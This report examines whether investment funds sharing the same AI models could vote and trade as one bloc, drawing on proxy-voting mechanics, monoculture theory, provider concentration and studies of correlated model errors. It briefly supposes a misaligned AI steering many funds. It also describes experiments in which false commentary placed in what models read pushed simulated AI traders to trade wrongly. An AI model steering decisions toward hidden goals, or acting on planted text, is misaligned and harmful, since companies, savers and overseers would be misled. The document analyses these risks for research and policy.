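# Whether investment funds that share AI models can act as one voting and trading bloc

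## The question and the ideas it rests on

Investment funds have begun to use general-purpose AI models to pick shares, trade them and decide how to vote at company meetings. Many of these funds use the same few models, often through the same software suppliers. The funds are formally separate businesses with separate clients, and each has small holdings. But their decisions may be linked through the models they share, and a company could then face something like a single large shareholder that doesn't appear on its share register.

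Suppose forty unconnected funds each hold 0.5% of the same listed company. A dissatisfied investor has put up rival candidates for the board, and before the vote each fund gives the same AI model the same public documents and asks which side to support. The model gives all forty the same answer and they follow it, so 20% of the company's shares are voted the same way. The funds have made no agreement, and none of them needs to know that the others asked. The shared answer could be a sensible judgement, a mistake, or one that somebody arranged.

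### Who owns, holds and votes the shares

Most people with money at stake in a company don't own its shares themselves. A saver who buys into a mutual fund (a pool of many savers' money) owns part of the fund, and the fund owns the shares. The saver gains or loses with the shares but has no vote in the company, and the fund's manager votes instead, according to SIFMA's *Asset Management Fundamentals* (2025), a primer from the trade association of American brokers, banks and asset managers. The manager is usually a separate firm that chooses the fund's investments for a fee. The fund's board typically delegates voting to the manager and oversees it, according to ICI's *Proxy Voting*, a page from the American fund industry's trade body. A large client with its own account can keep the votes or leave them to its manager.

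A custodian, usually a bank or broker, keeps the shares and passes on the paperwork. The SEC's *Concept Release on the U.S. Proxy System* (2010), a review by the American securities regulator, describes how shares are voted. For shares on deposit at the central depository, the company's register shows a single owner, the depository's nominee, Cede & Co. Before each meeting, the depository transfers its right to vote to the banks and brokers that hold shares through it. They send their customers a form, and whoever has authority over the shares fills in the instructions. This is called a proxy vote because the shareholder votes without attending the meeting. The custodian only passes on the instructions, so in the forty-fund case the managers normally decide how to vote.

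Institutional investors do not vote all the shares they own, however. Brav and Li (2026), in *Institutional Ownership Overstates Voting Power*, compared the holdings that American institutions report with the votes they report casting. Among institutions that vote at all, the average one votes 77% of its reported shares. In the largest companies, the ten biggest institutional investors together own about 45% of all shares but vote only about 38% of all shares. Brav and Li attribute the gap to contracts that let clients keep the right to vote, and they estimate that clients cast only about half of the votes that institutions do not.

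Managers can also give up their discretion on purpose. SEC guidance (2026) confirms that a manager and its client may agree not to vote, to abstain, to let the fund's investors decide ("pass-through" voting) or to split the fund's votes in the same proportion as the other shareholders' votes ("mirror" voting). Pass-through voting could break up a bloc if the investors do not all rely on the same chatbot. Mirror voting would not, because a fund that copies the other shareholders' split also copies the bloc's effect on it.

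### Votes and trades

A shareholder can press a company by voting or by trading its shares. Under state corporation law, as the SEC's review explains, shareholders elect the directors and approve or reject major transactions. A shareholder can also place an order large enough to move the share price, an effect traders call price impact. The price matters to a company that wants to raise money, pay its staff in shares or avoid a takeover. Shareholders vote on specific questions on fixed dates. They can trade every day, but the board cannot tell from a falling price what they want changed.

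A small shareholder has little reason to study either decision closely. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) describes the collective action problem for individual investors, whose stakes are usually too small to justify reading long proxy documents. A fund that owns half a percent of a company and has hundreds of others to follow faces much the same problem. According to ICI, the average mutual fund voted on 1,504 separate proposals in the 2017 season. Managers therefore buy help, and for years they have bought it mainly from proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, which tell investors how to vote and often cast the votes for them. An AI model can now do much of the same reading for less money, and it can also advise on the trades.

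### Shared models, monoculture and blocs

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many separate products. A vendor is a firm that sells funds a model, a platform, a data feed or a voting service. Funds that buy from rival vendors may be using the same foundation model, and funds that share a vendor may have chosen different models on its platform. An *allocator*, in this report, is any person, fund or program that decides where to invest money or how to vote the shares that money buys. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a paper on automated investment advice, notes that the AI agents serving millions of clients rely on a handful of foundation models.

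Computer scientists use the word monoculture, borrowed from the farming of a single crop, for many decision-makers' reliance on the same or very similar models. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that monoculture can do harm even without a shock that hits everyone at once, as a disease hits a crop. A group whose members all adopt one algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even when that algorithm is more accurate for each member individually.

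Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the danger. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) deals mainly with hiring. If every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm, an applicant whom the first employer passes over may still get the next job, because the favourite has already been hired. Sharing the algorithm changes neither the number of jobs nor the number of people without one. This argument does not apply to shareholder votes, because only one employer can hire the top candidate, while forty funds can all back the same director and their votes add up. Hedden and Raghavan do take seriously the objection that a crowd using one algorithm loses the information that many different judgements would have contained, and this objection applies fully to voting.

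Monoculture also differs from herding, the older worry about investors who ignore their own evidence and copy the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, put language models through classic laboratory experiments on herding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises the results: the models followed their own private signal 61–97% of the time, against 46–51% for finance professionals in the original experiment. These results are reassuring about imitation but have little bearing on monoculture. The forty funds agreed without watching one another, because the same model read the same documents for each of them.

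A bloc is a set of separately owned holdings whose votes or trades move together, with or without an agreement. The definition deliberately leaves out why they move together.

### The chain of conditions

For shared AI models to turn small holdings into a force that somebody can use against a company, six things have to be true together:

1. Many funds use the same model, or products built on it.
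2. The model gives them the same answer.
3. The answer survives each fund's own data, rules and human review.
4. The funds hold shares in the same company and have the authority to vote or trade them.
5. Their combined votes or trades change what the company does.
6. Somebody or something chooses which way the answer goes.

Small funds have an obvious reason to share a model. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, a memorandum from the communications firm Kekst CNC, Estin, Capuano and Fallati expect that most small and midsize institutions will lack the resources to build a voting engine, as J.P. Morgan has done, and that many will turn to widely available chatbots. But funds that share a model may still get different answers. When Estin and colleagues repeated identical queries about past board contests at different times and places, individual chatbots changed their recommendation at least once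 in 38% of the contests, so some of the forty funds might get the opposite advice by chance.

Each fund can then depart from the answer. It may have private research, a voting policy (the written rules from which it derives its votes) that already settles the matter, or a committee that disagrees. ICI points out that one manager's votes on a single proposal can differ between its clients. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* (2026) suggests that AI tools could widen such differences, leaving fewer predictable "house votes". Habit, however, makes departures less likely. In a speech that appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, the SEC official Brian Daly said that many managers use a proxy adviser's recommendations as their default instructions, and that overriding any default takes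 considerable effort. He did not say how often managers override the recommendations, but the mechanism is familiar and is not limited to human advisers.

Identical answers matter only where the funds own the same companies. Shared models might lead to both, since the model that advises on a vote may also have picked the shares. Institutional Investor reported a finding from the National Bureau of Economic Research that leading models put on average 41% of their model portfolios into semiconductor stocks, and favoured companies with nearly ten times the news coverage of the average public company. Funds that took such advice would own shares in the same companies. Heavily covered companies tend to be very large, though, so a small fund could buy only a tiny fraction of each. The funds would also need the right to vote their shares. At the average rate that Brav and Li found, forty funds that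 together owned 20% of a company would vote only about 15% of its shares.

A bloc that votes together may still not affect what a company does. SIFMA notes that most ballot items are uncontroversial, and these pass however any single group votes. A bloc is decisive only when switching its vote would change the result, and even then the result does not always bind the board. For example, the SEC's review describes a policy that most S&P 500 companies adopted between 2005 and 2007, under which a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, but the board may decline the offer.

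The chain so far leads to a bloc that nobody controls. Controlling it requires steering, which means deliberately shifting many funds' decisions by changing something they share. A vendor could do this by rewriting a standing instruction in its product, a model's developer by retraining the model, and an outsider by publishing text for the model to read. The one steering might also be a misaligned AI, which is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

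### Agreement, shared error and direction

When forty funds vote identically, an outside observer can't tell from the votes alone why they agreed. The possible causes differ a great deal, but discussions of AI in finance often treat them as the same.

Agreement is the normal case, and perhaps the harmless one. The deciders see the same facts and draw the same sound conclusion. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in a single asset whose true value they controlled. As they replaced traders who ordered at random with traders run by language models, the price followed the true value more closely. The models traded in the same direction because they could all detect that the asset was underpriced or overpriced.

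Shared error occurs when deciders are wrong in the same way. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. Although three different companies developed the models, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means that the errors rise and fall in perfect step. This figure cannot be applied directly to votes in board elections, but it does show that a fund may not escape a common mistake by switching to another company's model.

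To direct a group of funds, a party must want a particular result and be able to change the funds' shared input to get it. Proxy advisers are the closest existing example, at least as their critics describe them. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries In Proxy Voting*, argued that these firms can influence corporate policy "without having to buy a single share of stock". SIFMA's primer disputes the implication because managers make the final decision under their own guidelines. Both sides accept that whoever writes a recommendation could have written a different one.

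Only direction gives anyone power, because the party directing the forty funds could have made them all vote the other way. If the funds agree because the rival candidates really are better, the company's management can change the outcome by finding better candidates, and the model's developer has gained nothing it could use elsewhere. If the funds share an error, the company may suffer badly, but no one chose to harm it.

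Shared error and direction can produce the same trades. Ross and colleagues also ran their market with false commentary, which told every model in every round that the signal of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With language models as the only traders, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times what random traders alone produced. These trades would be shared error if the commentary were a rumour that spread by accident, but direction if somebody had planted it to push the price down. Anyone who controls what the models read could therefore use a known and predictable error to direct their trades.

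Financial regulators have mostly worried about market stability rather than influence over individual companies. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* lists supervisors, including the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund, that see herding and concentration as threats to stability because too many programs may sell at once and push prices down further than the news warrants. Such a fall can happen without anyone choosing it, and it hurts shareholders in many companies at once. Influence over a single company can leave the market calm. A board may lose an election, or drop a plan for fear of losing one, while the share price hardly moves.

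## Which models and vendors funds have in common

The forty funds in the example all asked one model. Real funds buy their technology in layers, and two funds can share one layer but no others. The effect depends on which layer they share. A shared risk formula can make funds sell on the same day, while a shared model can lead them to the same opinion of a company's directors.

### What funds share and what they set themselves

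Funds that use the same version of a foundation model share its training, including any tendencies in its answers that the training produced, and depend on the developer's timetable for changing it. The Bank of England convenes the AI Consortium, a group of firms and officials that discusses AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that vendors change their products at short notice and that firms see little of a model's design or update schedule. Each fund still writes its own questions, supplies its own documents and decides whether to act on the answer.

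A large manager can build its own system, as JPMorgan has for voting. But Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions* cites a survey for the Center for Audit Quality, an American audit industry group, in which only 38% of institutional investors had their own AI tools. Even a fund's own tool may run on another company's model. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 63% of financial firms run internal processes built on external foundation models.

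Funds may also share an investment platform, the software a manager uses to run its portfolios. The main example is Aladdin. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, built it for its own portfolios and also sells it to other investors, including competitors. Aladdin records a client's holdings, estimates their risks and handles the client's orders. Clients share the software and many of the risk calculations, but each chooses its own investments and limits, so two funds on Aladdin can hold opposite opinions of the same company. They would be less independent if they came to rely on an AI assistant inside the platform, because the vendor would choose the model and write its standing instructions for every client. BlackRock already offers one, called Aladdin Copilot.

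A risk model estimates how much a portfolio could lose. Funds that use the same one may hold quite different stocks and still sell together when the estimated risk exceeds their limits. This problem is older than AI. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* recounts that in October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of stock under formulas that sold as prices fell, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. In the paper's simulation, shared risk rules caused selling across the whole market. Shared foundation models mostly moved money between stocks as investors crowded into or out of particular companies, so they matter more for pressure on a single company.

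Funds also buy prices, company filings and news from common suppliers, though each fund chooses its own feeds and how to weight them. The supply of data seems less concentrated than that of models or cloud computing. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, the top three providers made up 33% of those named for data, 44% for models and 73% for cloud computing, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. But rival data suppliers often pass on the same company announcement, so the 33% figure probably understates how much text funds have in common.

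Private investors who use a consumer chatbot share nearly everything, including the vendor's default settings, and differ only in their questions and personal details. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, says four out of five 18- to 40-year-olds with little investing experience have turned to AI for help, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Help is a broad category. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* cites a survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions.

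### Research help and actual decisions

Almost every fund manager now uses generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) for something. AIMA, the trade body for hedge funds and similar managers, put the share at 95% in its release *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’* (2025), up from 86% in 2023. Large managers made up 60% of AIMA's fund manager sample, so the figure may be too high for small ones. In the Center for Audit Quality survey, 68% of institutional investors used AI moderately or extensively in investment research and decisions.

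Surveys find that most firms use AI, but few give it much autonomy over decisions. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* reports a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 73% of asset managers used AI for efficiency or as a "co-pilot", and only 5% used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions on recommendations or trades. The Bank of England's joint survey with the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), found a similar pattern. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades, even when they counted planned deployments. The sample is small and includes firms that are not funds.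 Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings come from 105 full responses and describe only the firms that took part.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a *Financial Times* report.

Few funds so far base their strategies on AI. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study in which Chen, Sialm and Xu classified 7,896 American hedge funds using the funds' own descriptions of their strategies. Funds that used AI to predict prices and generate trading signals made up about 2.7% of the sample in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024. Their returns also moved together less than those of other funds, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.021 against 0.124. This is good evidence that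 using AI does not in itself make funds alike, but weaker evidence about shared foundation models, because the data begin in 2005 and many of these funds were using machine learning long before general-purpose language models were on sale.

The low figures for autonomy are only partly reassuring. In the forty-fund example, the funds would still have formed a bloc even if people had approved every vote. The risk of a bloc depends on how often people who read the model's advice decide against it, which none of these surveys measured.

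Researchers have also tried to infer funds' AI use from their trades. For *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and answer questions about the companies' plans. They then tested whether adding these answers to ordinary financial data helped explain hedge funds' trades. By this measure, 19% of hedge funds relied on such information in 2022 and 18% in 2023. A fund whose human analysts reached the same conclusions from the same calls could also count as a user, although the researchers estimate that false positives are only about 2%. A later draft more than doubles the 2023 estimate, to over 40%.

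Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate AI adoption among institutions at about 70%. They derive this figure from the growing similarity of reported holdings, so it can't be used here as evidence that AI makes holdings similar.

### How concentrated the model providers are

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 when a single supplier has the whole market and 0.1 when ten suppliers have equal shares. If every customer uses exactly one supplier, the index is also the chance that two customers picked at random use the same one.

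One published set of shares for business spending on AI models comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. It gives 40% to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI, 21% to Google and 12% to everyone else. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, the company that its figures put first. The three named companies contribute:

0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² = 0.160 + 0.073 + 0.044 = 0.277

This is the 0.28 that *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* uses. The remaining 12% adds almost nothing if many small providers share it, and raises the total to 0.29 if one provider has it all. If the forty funds each used one provider in these proportions, the sixteen using the largest provider would together own 8% of the company, compared with 20% for all forty.

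Consumer chatbots are far more concentrated. The same paper cites data from StatCounter, a web traffic firm, that put one provider's share at 80.5% in September 2026, which gives an index of 0.66. At that share, 32 of the forty funds would use the same provider, and together they would own 16% of the company.

The British survey comes from a source with less at stake than Menlo. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest providers of models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms described. Given that total, the index could range from about 0.10, if the three are equal and many tiny providers share the rest, to about 0.29, if one of the three has nearly all of the 54%. Menlo's figure is near the top of that range. The two are not strictly comparable, because the survey counts relationships, so a model that a firm uses occasionally counts as much as its main system. The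 equivalent share in 2024 was 44%, but part of the rise may come from changes in the questions and in the firms that answered.

The Cambridge survey has the most direct figures on finance: 76% of financial firms use OpenAI, 57% Google and 35% Anthropic. Many firms use several providers, so these figures add up to more than 100% and can't be used in a Herfindahl index, but they do give a rough measure of overlap. Two of these firms picked at random have about a 58% chance of both using OpenAI for something, and at least 33% of firms must use both OpenAI and Google. A fund with two models can compare their answers, which might break up a bloc if the models disagree.

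Spiro found that errors correlate across three companies' models, which suggests that the index is wrong to treat rival models as unrelated. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* instead assumes that nearly half of the variation in models' views is common to all providers. It then calculates an effective number of independent deciders, which is the number of unrelated investors who would produce the same spread of total outcomes. At today's consumer concentration the number is 2.0, however many clients the models serve. Spreading the clients over an unlimited number of providers raises it only to 3.5.

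Market shares also don't show which models are behind the orders that reach the market. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with fifteen trading agents, five from each of three model families, which gives a concentration index of 0.33 by number of agents. When they added explanatory text to a layoff announcement, the agents running on Mistral went from trading at 14% of their opportunities to 75%, and their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Measured by orders, the index would be at least 0.42, although no agent had changed models. The models were small and the markets artificial, so the size of the effect may differ in real funds. But a follow-up with six new events also found that adding evaluative comments to identical facts changed which families traded.

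### When ChatGPT went down

Researchers have tested how much investors depend on ChatGPT by looking at what happened when it suddenly became unavailable. Market shares and surveys do not measure how much investors depend on a tool.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied eight major ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by about 10% of its average level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. The marked drop did not come until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders. The effect was stronger for companies with fresh news and for those with more of their shares owned by short-term institutional investors. The link to institutional ownership makes it seem that professionals were among the users, though the researchers could not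 see who was using ChatGPT.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examined whether ChatGPT leads private investors to trade in the same direction. It compared 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, which shows that they consult the tool before they trade but not that it sends them in the same direction. Share prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in five-minute returns accounted for 11.4% of their variation across the market during outages, against 17.0% at the comparison times. The balance between private investors' buying and selling became more erratic, but its average size did not change measurably.

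These results fit the idea that ChatGPT aligns its users' trades, and they are the closest thing to a direct test on real markets. However, they can't be linked to individual users. As the paper acknowledges, its data don't show what anyone asked ChatGPT or how any single investor traded, and if investors switched to another chatbot, the measured effect would be too small.

The evidence for hedge funds is only indirect. Sheng and colleagues found that funds whose trades tracked ChatGPT's answers earned higher returns, and that this advantage shrank when ChatGPT had more outages. This suggests that some funds were using ChatGPT, but gives little indication of whether they bought the same shares.

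A longer interruption began on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that analysts in Italy, who had lost the tool, then issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies and still had it. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, particularly for companies with fewer institutional investors. They also found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 9%, but this is less relevant here because it mainly reflects what investors thought the ban would do to those companies' businesses.

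All of these interruptions happened in 2023 and 2024, and each made a single product unavailable. Many financial firms now use more than one provider, so an outage at OpenAI might reduce trading less today than it did then.

### What nobody records

No public register shows which funds use which models, or for what. Large American institutions report their shareholdings every quarter, but not the tools they used to choose them. Investment advisers sometimes discuss AI in the free text of their SEC filings. Chen, Sialm and Xu used a language model to sort more than 116,000 of these filings into broad categories, ranging from AI that drives investment decisions to AI mentioned only in a risk warning.

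Regulators have little more information. Only 24% of the financial authorities in the Cambridge survey collect data on the industry's use of AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). The funds themselves may not fully know which models and vendors they have in common. In the British survey, only 24% of firms said they deeply understood the AI systems they buy, and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances, as 凤凰网 reports.

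## How alike AI models decide, and when agreement does harm

Funds that use the same model, or models from rival companies, act as a bloc only to the extent that their decisions are correlated. To measure this, researchers can give many models the same task and compare the answers. They usually report the pairwise correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two models' choices are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. In a large group, even a fairly low ρ matters a great deal.

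### How correlation shrinks a crowd

Suppose N allocators each make a decision. It could be the size of an order, or a vote that counts as 1 for the rival candidates and 0 for the board's. Each decision varies from one occasion to the next with variance σ² (the average squared distance from its mean), and every two allocators have the same correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average decision:

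Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N]

As more allocators join, their individual quirks cancel out, so the term (1−ρ)/N shrinks. The variance of the average still never falls below ρσ², because ρ does not depend on the number of allocators.

With n unrelated allocators the variance would be σ²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for n gives the effective number of independent deciders:

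n = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

For 100 allocators, n is 100 when ρ is 0, about 9.2 (100/10.9) when ρ is 0.1, and about 2.0 (100/50.5) when ρ is 0.5. Adding more allocators hardly raises n in the last two cases, because n can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 10 allocators | 40 allocators | 100 allocators | No limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
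| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Suppose each of the forty funds in the example holds 0.5% of a company and is equally likely to back either side. On average, they give the rival candidates 10% of the company's votes. If the funds decide independently, the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) is 1.6 percentage points. If their votes are correlated at ρ = 0.5, it is 7.2 points, so the funds often end up mostly on one side.

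A group of funds can contain a bloc even when the average correlation between their votes is low. If 20 of 100 funds always vote alike and the other 80 vote independently, the average correlation is below 0.04 and the formula gives about 21 independent deciders, but 20 votes still go the same way every time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar problem with language models that judge which of two answers is better. They built test data in which judges that tend to favour an answer because of its position failed together. The correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the group look more independent, but its majority verdicts became less reliable.

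The correlation ρ can describe either decisions or errors. The size of a bloc depends on the correlation between decisions, including those that agree because they are right. Whether the bloc does harm depends more on the correlation between errors, which most of the research measures.

### Seven models in the same market

Ross and colleagues tried to separate agreement justified by evidence from other agreement. If a share costs $100 and good evidence puts its value at $120, any sensible trader would buy it, so two models that both buy aren't necessarily unusually alike. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each model's orders responded to the gap between price and value, subtracted that response, and measured the correlation between models in what remained.

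The researchers tested seven models on 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario and compared all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models were more alike in their leftover behaviour, whether capability was measured by an exam of knowledge and reasoning or by ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

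They also calculated that averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance of the leftover part of the orders below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. The ratio of the two variances implies a ρ of about 0.48, so an unlimited number of such models would count as roughly two independent traders.

The leftover behaviour includes the models' common reactions to price trends and analysts' views, some of which may be sensible rather than errors. Averaging five answers also removes some of each model's randomness, so funds that ask only once would be somewhat less alike. The 21 pairs are not independent because they come from only seven models, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

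The finding on providers is weaker still. The paper lists eight models for these experiments, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out a provider effect. Most of the models are also small, cheap versions.

Hossain and colleagues tested stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each picked the better answer 91–93% of the time on a standard test set. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they count as 1.4 independent judges. By the same formula, the three models that Spiro tested on forecasting questions, with a correlation of 0.77, count as 1.2. Five small open models were more independent. Each judged under two styles of prompt, making ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, which count as 3.5 independent judges. These results support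 the link between capability and similarity, though judging answers is a different task from investing.

### Accurate signals and false commentary

In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. All the AI traders in a given market ran on the same model and received a noisy signal of this value. Net buying pushed the price up and net selling pushed it down. The researchers ran each condition five times with different random numbers and measured the tracking error, the average distance between price and true value.

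All three models tested improved prices, but by different amounts. In a market of AI traders only, the pricing error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more aggressively on a given mispricing left smaller errors. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, left the largest error because it traded the most cautiously.

The researchers then added eight items of commentary to what every trader read in each round. When the comments were generic and had no consistent message, every order the models placed still moved the price towards the true value. The false commentary said the signal was too high and told traders to act on a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120, models that followed this commentary treated an asset priced near 100 as too expensive and sold it. In markets of AI traders only, the share of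 orders that moved the price the right way dropped to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. The orders that moved it the wrong way raised the tracking error to several times that of random traders.

This experiment shows how much damage a shared input can do, but not that greater capability caused the damage. The traders in each market were copies of one model, and the text they read contained an instruction as well as a claim. Unrelated models would have made the same mistake if they had all believed the text. In an appendix, Ross and colleagues divide the leftover behaviour into a part shared by one family of models, a part shared by all traders because they face the same circumstances, and a part specific to each trader. Mixing models from different families reduces only the family part, so it does little to protect against a false story that every trader reads.

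The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to real markets. The researchers ran each false-commentary setting only three times. The simulation also had no informed human traders, who could have bought the underpriced asset for profit and partly corrected its price. Shareholder votes have no comparable correction, because nobody earns a quick profit by voting against a mistaken majority.

### Shared mistakes across hundreds of models

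A larger study outside finance, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Switching suppliers from one to the other would have left a fund with almost all of the same mistakes.

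Comparing the models with random guessing overstates how alike they are, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Even unrelated decision-makers, whether people or models, would therefore agree more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, as Ross and colleagues' results would suggest. They also found that, after allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. They compared hundreds of models, so this is better evidence than Ross and colleagues' three pairs. Choosing models from different companies seems to reduce shared error somewhat, but much of it remains.

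In the part of their study closest to a fund's work, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from every model's score, so any oddity in that rating appears as an error shared by all the models.

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so accurate models can look alike just because they are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from accuracy alone and dividing the remainder by its maximum possible value. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within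 a band. Similarity still rose with capability, and harder questions explained little of the increase. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind a fund would normally use.

Many questions on a company's ballot have no correct answer. Whether a chief executive's pay is excessive, for example, depends partly on values. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) studied another task with no correct answer, choosing between sentences, and found that models agreed with one another more than human readers did. Choosing between sentences is very different from voting on pay, but the paper compares models with humans, which most studies of model similarity don't do. Human fund managers don't decide independently either, so that comparison is needed to judge how much more alike the models make their decisions.

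### Why a better shared algorithm can lower welfare

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that funds might keep using shared models even if those models made their decisions worse. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can get its list from its own human evaluator, or from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

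The firm that chooses first is better off with the algorithm, but the decision is harder for the firm that chooses second. If both use the algorithm, the top candidate is already taken, and the second firm must take the next name on the same list. Its own evaluator would give it a fresh opinion and might spot someone the algorithm had underrated.

The proof begins with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator, because an independent opinion is useful. As the algorithm improves, this advantage shrinks until the firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, a firm using an evaluator would do better still if its rival also used one, because a less accurate rival leaves stronger candidates behind. Both firms would therefore be better off if both used evaluators than if both used the algorithm. If the algorithm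 then improves very slightly, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, although they would still gain by both giving it up.

The theorem requires some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, and it shows only that such a level of accuracy exists. A sufficiently accurate algorithm improves the result for everyone. In a hiring simulation with real language models, Kim and colleagues found that firms got the best candidates when each used a recent model from one of several companies. These models were more alike than models picked at random, but their accuracy outweighed the lost variety. Among firms using language models, results were worst when all of them used the same one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem a grave risk to overall welfare.

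Votes don't involve the competition for candidates that drives the theorem, but they can still lose information when funds share a model. Suppose each of the forty funds, judging independently, would pick the better board 60% of the time. An outright majority of them would be right in about 87% of elections. If all forty instead follow a shared model that is right 80% of the time, each fund does better than it would alone, but the group is right in only 80% of elections. Many real funds already follow the same proxy adviser, so their votes are less independent than in this example and they would lose less accuracy as a group by sharing a model.

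### What could make real funds differ

Laboratory estimates of ρ usually come from models that read the same material and answer the same question. Real funds add their own prompts, data, training and rules, but the evidence on how much these lower ρ is uneven.

Rewording a prompt seems to do little to make models' decisions differ. On Hossain and colleagues' main test set, judges with the same style of prompt were no more alike than judges with different styles. But both styles asked which of two answers was better. If one fund tells a model to weigh carbon emissions and another tells it to consider only profits, they are asking different questions and should get more varied answers. Funds that use a vendor's standard prompt could lose this variety. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a simulated stress test in which shared prompts concentrated the actions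 of AI trading agents.

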